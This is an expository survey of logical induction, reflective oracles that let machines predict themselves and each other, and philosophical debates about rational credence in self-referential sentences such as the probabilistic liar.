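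When the frequency of true sentences settles down, a logical inductor is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the sentences it prices near 80% are true in the long run. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a reasoner could improve its record by giving 80% to some sentences it was sure of. More strongly, if the frequency settles down for the sentences picked out by a weighting of the kind defined above, the prices show no lasting bias under that weighting. The average error also approaches 0 for any sequence in which an efficient program can determine whether each sentence is true before the logical inductor has to price the next one.

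### No guarantee for any particular day

Almost all of these results are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days, and all the guarantees would still hold. When they say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that for any distance we choose, the price on day n is within that distance of the right value from some day onward, but they put no limit on when that day comes.

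The market may take an extremely long time to learn a pattern that only a complicated program can detect. The argument that limited trader 3's gains to $768 gives a limit that doubles with each place down the list. For the hundredth trader, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, even if it never risks as much as $1. The market may never be inaccurate enough for this trader to win anything like that much, but the argument does not rule it out.

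Searching for a single day's prices in the way described is also very slow. For 30 sentences, there are about a billion combinations of true and false, and more than 10⁶⁰ ways to choose prices in whole cents. A cleverer search could skip most of them, but the argument about Sₙ shows that no method can calculate the prices in polynomial time.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on its convergence rate. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In the shorter 2017 paper, they add that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. We can prove that its prices will eventually follow a pattern without being able to explain why a new theorem changed a particular price.

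"Logical Induction" argues for its criterion mainly by showing how much follows from it. The paper lists 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner with limited time. Its algorithm was designed for only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient traders, but the paper proves that it also has ten others, including calibration and non-dogmatism. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of what makes a reasoner's credences reasonable. But a reasoner can meet the criterion and still have absurd credences for longer than anyone will use it, so meeting the criterion isn't enough for good reasoning.

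A logical inductor cannot choose which questions to work on. It takes in theorems in whatever sequence the deductive process supplies them, and it uses its computing time to process the orders of all the traders, whether or not anyone needs the resulting prices. By contrast, a person who needs the answer to one question by tonight will work on that question and ignore most others, and Hacking's gambler had to decide whether calculating a digit of pi was worth the effort.

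Levine suggests that an agent about to deal with an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor's price for "this program will cooperate with me" while it is still looking for a proof. To rely on that price, the agent would need to know how wrong the price of this one sentence could be on the day it has to act, and the logical induction criterion sets no limit on that error.

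## How can a randomising oracle let machines predict themselves?

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step, and an *oracle machine* is a program that can put questions to it. With access to a *reflective oracle*, a machine can find the output probabilities of other machines, and its own, to any desired accuracy, but no program can compute the oracle itself. A logical inductor, by contrast, runs on an ordinary computer, but nobody can know how wrong its current price for a particular sentence is.

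### Why a predictor is missing from its own list of hypotheses

Solomonoff's universal predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next bit. It uses a weighted average over a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible string of bits. If a hypothesis has weight w, the predictor gives any string at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, so it never predicts much worse overall than any hypothesis on the list.

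No computable predictor can have every computable sequence on its list. If a program can compute the predictor's forecasts, a *contrarian* program can estimate the forecast for the next bit to within one percentage point, then output 1 if its estimate for a 1 is below 50% and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the bit that actually comes next more than a 51% chance, so its probability for the contrarian's first n bits is at most 0.51ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. But if the contrarian's sequence were on the list with positive weight w, that probability could never fall below w.

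*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that Solomonoff's own list also includes hypotheses that leave some probability unassigned, because their programs may get stuck before producing the next bit. A machine can list all of these hypotheses, and their weighted average is one of them. But the average's forecasts for the next bit are in general only limit-computable, so the other programs on the list can't use them.

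A machine could compute these forecasts with a halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program halts. However, a contrarian with the same oracle could then defeat the predictor, because the predictor's list covers only programs without one. If we extend the list to programs that use the halting oracle, computing the new predictor's forecasts takes a stronger oracle, which the contrarian can use too. Kusum notes that every deterministic oracle has this problem. Each stronger oracle leads to a new predictor that it can't compute, much as each language in Tarski's hierarchy needs another to define its truth.

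The same difficulty arises when two machines try to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs, and each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Correct predictions would not help either, because whichever player was going to lose would foresee it and switch.

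Game theory solves this by letting players choose at random. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. But the standard theory treats the players as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary machines in the world that get their randomness from the oracle they consult.

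### What the oracle answers

A query to a reflective oracle names a machine, a history (the bits the machine has seen so far) and a threshold p, which is a rational number from 0 to 1. Assume for now that the machine always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, and let q be the probability that it outputs 1 after that history. The oracle then follows three rules:

- If q > p, it answers "above".
- If q < p, it answers "below".
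- If q = p, it can give either answer, and can choose between them at random.

The machine in the query may itself consult the same oracle. Calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query. An oracle is *reflective* if it obeys these rules for every machine, history and threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues' original version had no histories. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) adds them so that machines can predict sequences and respond to earlier moves in a game.

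Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers "above" for the threshold 1/2, "below" for 3/4 and "above" for 5/8. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten queries find the probability to within about 0.001.

### The machine that does the opposite

Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on a mechanical version of the probabilistic liar. This machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 1/2, then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below".

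Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "above" to this query. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "above". Then r would be 1, and the machine would never output 1.
- If 1 − r were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "below". Then r would be 0, and the machine would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so r is 1/2. Every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2. If we change the threshold to 0.3, the same reasoning shows that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle answers "above" with probability 0.7.

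The machine can't make the oracle wrong by querying it more than once. Suppose it makes the query with threshold 1/2 twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are "below". If the oracle answers "above" with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − r)². This must again be exactly 1/2, so r is about 29%.

A machine can also make the same query twice. If the answers differ, it can be certain that the probability it asked about exactly equals the threshold, which probabilistic reflection never allows. But identical answers do not rule out equality, so the machine has no reliable test for it.

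### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof that such an oracle exists uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof for probabilistic reflection, but here the fixed point is two sets of numbers that agree with each other rather than a credence for each sentence.

1. A candidate gives every query a probability that the oracle will answer "above". It also gives every machine, including one stopped partway through a calculation, a guess at the probability that it will output 1.
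2. To revise the guess for a machine, we look one step ahead. If the machine stops with output 1 or 0, the new guess is 1 or 0. If it does an ordinary calculation, we use the old guess for the state it reaches. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, we average the old guesses for the two states that could follow. For example, if the candidate's probability of "above" is 0.4, the state after that answer gets a weight of 0.4 and the other gets 0.6.
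3. To revise the answer to a query, we compare the old guess for the machine with the threshold. The new probability of "above" is 1 if the guess is higher and 0 if it is lower. If they are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed.
4. The allowed revisions of a candidate form a convex set that is never empty, and they stay allowed in the limit. Kakutani's theorem therefore guarantees a candidate that is one of its own allowed revisions.

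In this candidate, the guess for each machine is at least the probability that it outputs 1 within any given number of steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within that number. If the machine always finishes, the two bounds converge to the probability that it outputs 1 as the number of steps grows, so the guess is correct.

The proof does not say how to find the candidate. Fallenstein and colleagues give a more practical method for a finite set of queries, provided the machines in those queries make a limited number of calls, all from the same set. They construct a game in which the players' strategies supply the oracle's answers, so any procedure for finding Nash equilibria will find suitable answers. The game for the machine that does the opposite has three players. One chooses the oracle's answer, another supplies an independent copy of that choice for the machine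 to use, and the third plays a form of Matching Pennies that forces the copy to have the right probability.

### Machines that never finish

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle answers every query about this machine as if the machine output 1 with a fixed probability q. The existence proof allows any value of q from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 of probability between the two outputs.

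A second machine can turn this into an output. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, queries the oracle to narrow down q, and outputs 1 if the random number is below q and 0 if it is above. It finishes with probability 1 because it never runs the first machine. Wyeth and colleagues use this method to *complete* every machine, so that its probabilities for the next bit add up to 1. A list of hypotheses can then include every program, without anyone determining which programs finish.

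Completion does not solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program never halts, neither does the machine, and q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer "above" does not prove that the program halts.

The oracle can, however, decide any sentence that PA proves or disproves. Suppose a machine searches through PA's proofs and outputs 1 if it finds a proof of φ, or 0 if it finds a proof of ¬φ. If φ is a claim about a digit of pi, one query reveals the result, however long the calculation would take. If φ is Con(PA) and PA is consistent, the search never ends, and the oracle can use any value of q.

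An oracle machine can use such searches to build a completion of PA. It goes through all the sentences in order and, for each sentence φ, asks the oracle about a search for a proof or disproof of φ from PA and the sentences kept so far, with a threshold of 1/2. It keeps φ if the answer is "above" and ¬φ if the answer is "below". The answer is always "above" when PA and the kept sentences prove φ, and always "below" when they disprove it, so the machine never introduces a contradiction.

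Some of the oracle's answers may be random, so different runs can produce different completions. The probability that a sentence is in the completion is a coherent credence in that sentence, and an oracle machine can estimate this credence by querying the oracle about the procedure itself. No ordinary program can compute coherent credences over PA, so none can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities.

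These credences, like any coherent credences over PA, leave no room for doubt about a digit of pi. Reflective oracles let a machine predict itself, but unlike logical induction, they do not describe an agent that has yet to finish a calculation.

### A predictor on its own list

Wyeth and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and take as hypotheses all the completed machines that use it. They prove that one of these machines predicts at least as well as the weighted average of them all. This machine needs its own earlier forecasts to calculate the next one. It gets them by querying the oracle about its own code, because running a copy of itself would never end.

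The contrarian is now on the list too. It queries the oracle on whether the predictor's forecast for a 1 is above or below 1/2, then outputs the bit that is less likely according to the forecast. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the contrarian's output is certain and the forecast is wrong by more than 1/2. With probability 1, a predictor with the contrarian on its list makes errors of that size only finitely many times. So from some point on, its forecast must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answers determine the contrarian's bits.

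Kusum, in a fellowship project that Wyeth co-supervised, uses the same property to study sequences that are only partly predictable. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, but the other bits follow no computable rule. No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, so the usual guarantees for Solomonoff's method do not apply. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary method can fail to learn this pattern, but a version rescaled to leave no probability unassigned does learn it.

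Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule for every second bit and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. Every machine with the oracle has access to those forecasts, and a program can compute the hypothesis from them, so the hypothesis is on the list. Suppose its weight is 1/1000. The hypothesis and the predictor make identical forecasts for the unpredictable bits, so only the repeated bits matter, and the hypothesis gives each of those probability 1. The product of the predictor's probabilities for all the repeated bits can therefore never fall below 1/1000. This means the predictor can give a repeated bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, since 0.9⁶⁶ is less than 1/1000.

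This result limits the number of mistakes, which the logical induction criterion does not do, but it gives no indication of when they will happen. Kusum extends the result to computable rules that give only a range of probabilities, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". If a random process obeys the rule, the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1. The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence.

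Kusum then asks whether someone who could see only the predictor's forecasts could work out every hypothesis on the list. This is possible if we alter the predictor slightly. Number all the pairs of a hypothesis and a history, and let p be the hypothesis's probability of a 1 after that history. We store p for pair number 1 in the forecast after the string 0, for pair number 2 after 10, for pair number 3 after 110, and so on, by changing the forecast for a 1 to

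1/3 + p/3.

If p is 0.6, for example, the altered forecast is about 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6. Any sequence passes through at most one of these special strings, since each ends at the sequence's first 0. At that point, the altered predictor gives the next bit at least a third of the probability the original gives it, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence is also at least a third of the original's. The altered predictor is also on the list, as is any hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts. The forecasts therefore determine exactly the hypotheses on the list.

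This result shows that such a predictor exists, but only because Kusum deliberately stores the information in it. Recovering a hypothesis requires the predictor's forecasts after strings that may never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor's forecasts also determine the whole list.

### Agents that model one another

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions as well as predictions. Suppose it has two actions, whose expected values v₀ and v₁ lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a machine that outputs 1 with probability

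(v₁ − v₀ + 1)/2.

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent needs only one query to choose. For example, if v₀ is 0.20 and v₁ is 0.15, the probability is 0.475, so the oracle answers "below" and the agent takes action 0. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

The values can depend on other agents that use the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, if the first player were more likely to choose heads, the second would always choose tails, so the first would always choose tails too. The players' choices are consistent only if both choose heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and each other's programs.

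Players who do not know each other's strategies have to learn them. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a game that repeats forever will learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium if each starts with some positive probability for the strategies the others are actually using. This positive probability, called the *grain of truth*, is hard to guarantee because a player's best response to their beliefs may be a strategy that nobody considered possible, just as Solomonoff's predictor is too powerful for its own hypotheses to use.

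In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies without this gap. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the case that interested Kalai and Lehrer, and supply a proof. Their set contains every strategy that a machine can compute with the shared oracle, including a best response to beliefs spread over the whole set.

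If players who do not know the rules of the game always choose what looks best, they may never try the actions that would correct their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1.

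Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent in 2023. It predicts its later moves instead of planning them all, and chooses the best next move given that prediction. For their results, Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered, but they did not construct a set of strategies for which this was true. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set.

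*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice may therefore cooperate, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires both to defect.

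Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth for a list that includes every computable universe. They report that their agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs. Its actions may not be optimal in fact, because observation corrects only its forecasts of what happens. For example, an agent that always cooperates never sees how its copy would have behaved if it had defected.

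### What the oracle costs

Leike and colleagues found a limit-computable reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extended their method to machines with more than two possible outputs. The method lists all queries and builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it assigns answer probabilities to only the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and checks them by running the machines for k steps. It then looks for a slightly adjusted version that covers one more query. If none passes the checks, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

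Each stage has finitely many options, and a complete reflective oracle exists, so the choice at every stage eventually stops changing. Nobody can calculate when this happens, so an agent relying on the current version could not bound the error in its forecasts, as with a logical inductor's prices.

The machines must also use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other and can keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. If one driver's oracle produces the left equilibrium and the other's produces the right, each driver makes a certain but wrong prediction about the other, and they crash.

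Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate people. The assumption is more reasonable for one agent predicting itself, which can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. They speculate that members of the same culture might share something like a common oracle.

Even with a single agent, different oracles can satisfy the definition, because it leaves many answers open. For example, suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 1/2, and outputs 1 if the answer is "above". Depending on the oracle, that probability can be 0, 1/2 or 1, the same three values that probabilistic reflection allows for a truth-teller sentence. If a machine never halts, the oracle can assign any probability to its outputting 1.

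Oracles can also store arbitrary information in their answers about machines that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any process that generates random bits, computable or not, there is a reflective oracle for which the agent's list of hypotheses includes that process. No single oracle does this for every process, because there are more processes than programs. An agent's hypotheses therefore depend on which oracle we choose, and the definition doesn't settle that choice. Every computable process is on the list whichever reflective oracle we choose, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other process always is.

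## What should an agent believe when its belief decides whether a sentence is true?

Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She can't hide how confident she is, so she will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be is below 1/2. Campbell-Moore adapts this example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. If Alice knows how her boss thinks and knows her own credences, what should she believe?

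Alice's promotion behaves like π, the probabilistic liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 1/2. Consistency results show which combinations of principles an agent can satisfy, but not which credence in π would be reasonable. For ordinary sentences, philosophers defend the probability laws with an argument from accuracy and another from betting. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that when a sentence's truth depends on the agent's credence in it, the argument from accuracy can require the agent to break those laws.

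### Why accuracy usually favours coherence

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true sentence or to 0 for a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared error, so a credence of 0.7 in a true sentence has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. We add up the errors for all the sentences we care about.

Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that it will rain and credence 1 that it will not. Their total squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have a lower error either way, 1.125 if it rains and 0.125 if it does not. Whenever credences are incoherent, some coherent credences have a lower squared error in every possible world, but no alternative has a lower error than coherent credences in every world.

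James Joyce introduced the argument in 1998. It does not involve bets, unlike the pragmatic defences of coherence that Joyce (2009) traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

### Caie's change to the argument

The argument about rain compares two pairs of credences under the same weather, which is fair because your credences don't affect whether it rains. But your credence in π can affect whether π is true.

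Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in π and credence 1 in ¬π. Since its credence in π is not below 0.5, π is false, and the agent's total error is 0.25. By the usual argument, the agent should switch to 0.25 and 0.75. But that would make π true and raise the error to 1.125.

Caie therefore proposes scoring each set of credences only in the world that would be actual if the agent had them. The table shows some of the options.

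| Credence in π | Credence in ¬π | Is π true? | Error on π | Error on ¬π | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | yes | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | 0.2601 | 0.2601 | 0.5202 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | no | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

No pair of credences has a lower error than the last one. If the credence in π is at least 0.5, then π is false and the error on it is at least 0.25. If the credence is below 0.5, then π is true and the error is more than 0.25. The error on π is therefore smallest at credence 0.5, where π is false and the agent can avoid any error on ¬π by giving it credence 1.

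On Caie's standard, the most accurate agent is certain of ¬π but gives π a credence of one half. A coherent agent can't do this, because its credences in π and ¬π must add up to 1. That makes its error on ¬π the same as its error on π, so its total error is at least 0.50.

### What else the score would require

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in a 2015 paper and developed the reply in the 2016 thesis. The thesis shows that Caie's standard requires an agent to do much more than break one law of probability.

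For example, this standard can require an agent to give different credences to obviously equivalent sentences. If we score the agent on π and on "π and π", the best credences are 0.5 in π, which makes both sentences false, and 0 in "π and π". If we allow credences outside the range 0 to 1, a negative credence can even score best. Take a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes the sentence false, with an error of 0.0625, while no credence from 0 to 1 has an error below 0.25.

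A defender of Caie could add rules that forbid negative credences and require equal credences in equivalent sentences. But accuracy was supposed to justify such rules, and under Caie's standard it no longer does.

Caie's accuracy standard also conflicts with introspection. Let δ be the sentence "The agent's credence in δ is at most 1/2". The best credence by this standard is exactly 1/2, which makes δ true with an error of 0.25. The agent's credence in δ is then at most 1/2, but the agent has only 1/2 credence that this is so. Caie had also argued for incoherence on the ground that coherence conflicts with introspection, but an agent that gives up coherence to follow his standard can still lose introspection.

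Campbell-Moore proves that someone who can choose the sentence has great freedom over which credences the standard requires. Suppose we want an agent to have credence 0.9 in a sentence and 0.3 in its negation. If the sentence is true, these credences have a total squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. We can construct the sentence so that it is true if the agent has exactly these credences, or if the agent's credences would have an error above 0.10 were the sentence true. Otherwise it is false. Any other credences either make the sentence true and have an error above 0.10, or are close to the values for a true sentence and make it false, which also gives them a larger error. The agent therefore does best with 0.9 and 0.3, but only because of how we built the sentence.

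### The betting version

If agents buy and sell bets at prices equal to their credences, every agent is guaranteed to lose money on π. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if π is true. An agent with a credence of at least 0.5 in π will pay at least 50 cents for the ticket, but that credence makes π false, so the agent loses everything it paid. An agent with a credence below 0.5 will sell the ticket for less than 50 cents, but that credence makes π true, so the agent must pay the buyer $1.

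If a test rules out every credence, an agent cannot use it to choose between them. Caie suggests that the agent should instead minimise its possible loss. Suppose a bookie trades one ticket on π and one on ¬π with the agent, and chooses whether to buy or sell each. If the agent's credences are 0.5 in π and 0.5 in ¬π, it can lose 50 cents on each ticket, for a total of $1. If they are 0.5 and 1, it loses 50 cents on the first ticket and nothing on the second, so the incoherent credences again do better.

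However, this depends on which bets we count. If the bookie sells the agent both tickets, the agent with credences of 0.5 and 1 pays $1.50 for a package certain to pay $1. The coherent agent pays $1 and breaks even. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences minimise the loss on the π ticket, the ¬π ticket and the package at once.

How we combine the losses also matters. Patrick LaVictoire suggested to Campbell-Moore that we look only at the largest loss on a single ticket. The coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 then do as well as 0.5 and 1, since the largest loss is 50 cents in both cases. Campbell-Moore rejects this rule because it lets the agent lose money on ¬π that it could have kept.

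Adding up the losses on single tickets is the same as adding up the distances between credences and truth values without squaring them. This can give a different answer from the squared error. Campbell-Moore's example is a sentence that is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and the agent's credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Two pairs of credences are candidates for the best score, and both make the sentence true.

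| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Total betting loss | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $0.60 | 0.20 |

The first pair loses less money, but the second has the smaller squared error, so nobody can accept both standards. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie does not think that betting arguments show what an agent should believe, so he can drop the betting version. But most pairs of accuracy measures also disagree about some sentence. We don't have to choose a measure in ordinary cases, because many of them support the same conclusion, that credences should be coherent, but we do have to choose one under Caie's standard.

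In response to the betting argument, Campbell-Moore argues that an agent shouldn't always use its credences as prices. An agent that knows its credence in π is 0.3 can work out that π is true, so it should be willing to pay up to $1 for the ticket. Prices and credences should also differ in other cases, such as when the bookie knows more than the agent or offers a bet only when the agent will lose it.

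This avoids the guaranteed loss, but it makes the credence hard to interpret. An agent that has worked out that π is true, and would therefore pay 99 cents for a ticket on π, seems nearly certain of π. Campbell-Moore considers moving the agent's credence to match its price. But a credence of 1 would make π false, so the right price would be 0, and a credence of 0 would make π true again. Campbell-Moore therefore suggests that the agent should perhaps accept a permanent gap between its prices and its credences.

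### Scoring a belief from where the agent stands

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein defend the idea that accuracy is the fundamental aim of belief, but distinguish the act of forming a belief from the state of having it. A good act may change the world so that the belief is accurate, while a good state fits the world as it is. On their view, Caie's score evaluates the act, but a theory of rational belief should evaluate the state.

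The difference shows up even without a paradox. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) adapts an example from William James in which a climber can escape from the Alps only by jumping across a chasm. The more confident he is, the better his run-up, and his chance of making the jump equals his credence that he will. If we score the act of forming a credence x, the expected squared error on this one claim is x(1 − x), which is 0 if he is certain of success or of failure and highest at one half. But any credence he has matches his chance, so he has no reason to think a different one would fit the facts better.

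For π, Campbell-Moore compares three ways to find the best credences for an agent that now has credence 1/3 in π and 2/3 in ¬π:

- Scoring the act, as Caie does, favours 0.5 and 1.
- Using the agent's present credences to calculate an expected error favours the credences it already has. Their expected error is 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Caie's pair.
- Working out which world the agent is in, and scoring every option there, favours 1 and 0. The agent knows that its credence in π is 1/3, so it knows that π is true.

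The second method supports the usual laws, because every coherent agent expects its own credences to have the lowest squared error. Campbell-Moore objects that this method ignores whether the agent is right about itself. Suppose Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails, but also certain that her credence in heads is 1. Her credences can be coherent, and by this method they look best to her, but she is wrong about her credence in heads, which is actually 0.

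Campbell-Moore prefers methods of the third kind, which use what the agent knows about how the world depends on its credences, as do Konek and Levinstein. Under these methods, however, the agent's credence in π never settles and keeps switching between 0 and 1, as in the revision approach.

Caie's agent can defend its credences against the charge of absurdity by pointing to their accuracy. An observer would record an error of 0.25 for it and at least 0.50 for any coherent agent, and the agent can work this out itself before it forms any credence in π. The difficulty is that once it has a credence of 0.5 in π, it knows what that credence is and can infer that π is false. It then knows its credence is inaccurate, but it doesn't lower it to 0 because of what would happen if it did.

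That is a serious objection to Caie's standard, but it applies equally to a coherent agent that has credence 0.5 in π and knows it. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer coherence as long as both agents know their exact credences.

An agent that satisfies probabilistic reflection escapes the objection. Its credence in π is exactly 0.5, but it is certain only that this credence is extremely close to 0.5, so it does not know whether π is true. A credence of 0.5 is reasonable from the agent's standpoint only because the agent does not know the exact value. The observer, who does know it, can see that π is false and still records a total error of 0.50.

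### A paradox about what it is rational to believe

If the agent's own view sets the standard, we might at least expect its credences to fit what it takes the rational credences to be. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, shows that even a very weak requirement of this kind leads to a contradiction. Let Cr(A) be the ideally rational credence in A. The requirement is that

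Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

It is never rational to give any credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". Now let L be a sentence provably equivalent to Cr(L) = 0, the claim that the rational credence in L is 0.

1. By the requirement, "L and Cr(L) = 0" has rational credence 0.
2. Since Cr(L) = 0 is equivalent to L, that sentence is equivalent to "L and L", and so to L. Therefore Cr(L) = 0.
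3. But Cr(L) = 0 is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
4. The rational credence in something we have proved is not 0, which contradicts step 2.

Van Fraassen's same-time principle leads to a similar contradiction, but it covers every credence, and many philosophers reject it for other reasons. Schechter's requirement covers only credence 0. The argument also does not use proof by contradiction or the rule that every sentence is either true or false, which many solutions to the ordinary liar paradox give up. We could reject the requirement, but Schechter thinks this would mean giving up any principle that connects our credences with what we think they should be.

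Scoring the act of belief does not give a sensible answer here either. Suppose L is about the agent's own credence instead of the ideally rational one. A credence of 0 makes L true, with an error of 1. Any positive credence makes L false, so a credence of 0.1 has an error of 0.01, and a credence of 0.01 has an error of 0.0001. For every positive credence, a smaller positive one has a lower error, so there is no best credence.

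Schechter also considers the response that there is no rational credence in L. The drawback is that L seems perfectly meaningful, yet no credence in it would be rational.

### Suspending judgment

Bowen argues that an agent should suspend judgment on the probabilistic liar, neither believing nor disbelieving it. Bowen models this attitude with *imprecise credences*, which represent an agent by a set of credence functions instead of one. This weakens the requirement that an agent have a single coherent credence function, but does not allow arbitrary incoherent credences.

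Bowen takes the whole set of functions to represent a definite attitude, although a set could also represent a vague attitude, with each function as one way to make it precise. On Bowen's view, an agent's basic beliefs are comparisons, such as "A is at least as likely as B", and the agent can definitely lack some of them. If some functions in the set make A more likely than B and others make it less likely, the agent has no view about which is more likely.

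A set of credence functions can be stable where a single credence is not, as with Campbell-Moore's pair of functions, one giving π credence 0 and the other credence 1. It is harder to show that suspending judgment is more accurate than Caie's pair of credences. Campbell-Moore reports that no measure can give every set of credences a single accuracy score and also keep a property accuracy measures normally need, which is that each coherent state, judged by its own credences, has a better expected score than any alternative. Campbell-Moore suggests giving a set of credences a set of scores, one for each function, but it is not clear what it means to minimise a set of numbers. Someone who thinks the observer's score settles the matter will want a way to compare Bowen's agent with Caie's, and neither Bowen's set nor Campbell-Moore's set of scores yet provides one.

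Suspending judgment also leads to a new paradox. Let β be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent either suspends judgment on β or has a credence in it below 1/2. If the agent suspends judgment, β is true, so it seems the agent should believe β. But a high credence makes β false. Philosophers call this a *revenge problem*, because the solution to one paradox is used to construct another.

Bowen argues that it should be indeterminate which attitude an agent has toward sentences about the contents of its own set of credences. We can represent such an agent by a set of sets of credences, where each inner set is one way to make its attitude precise. But we can then construct a sentence about whether the agent's attitude is indeterminate, and Bowen accepts that this produces another revenge problem, which needs another level of indeterminacy. Like Tarski's hierarchy of languages, this endless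 series of levels resolves each paradox we can state at a given level, but no single level resolves them all.
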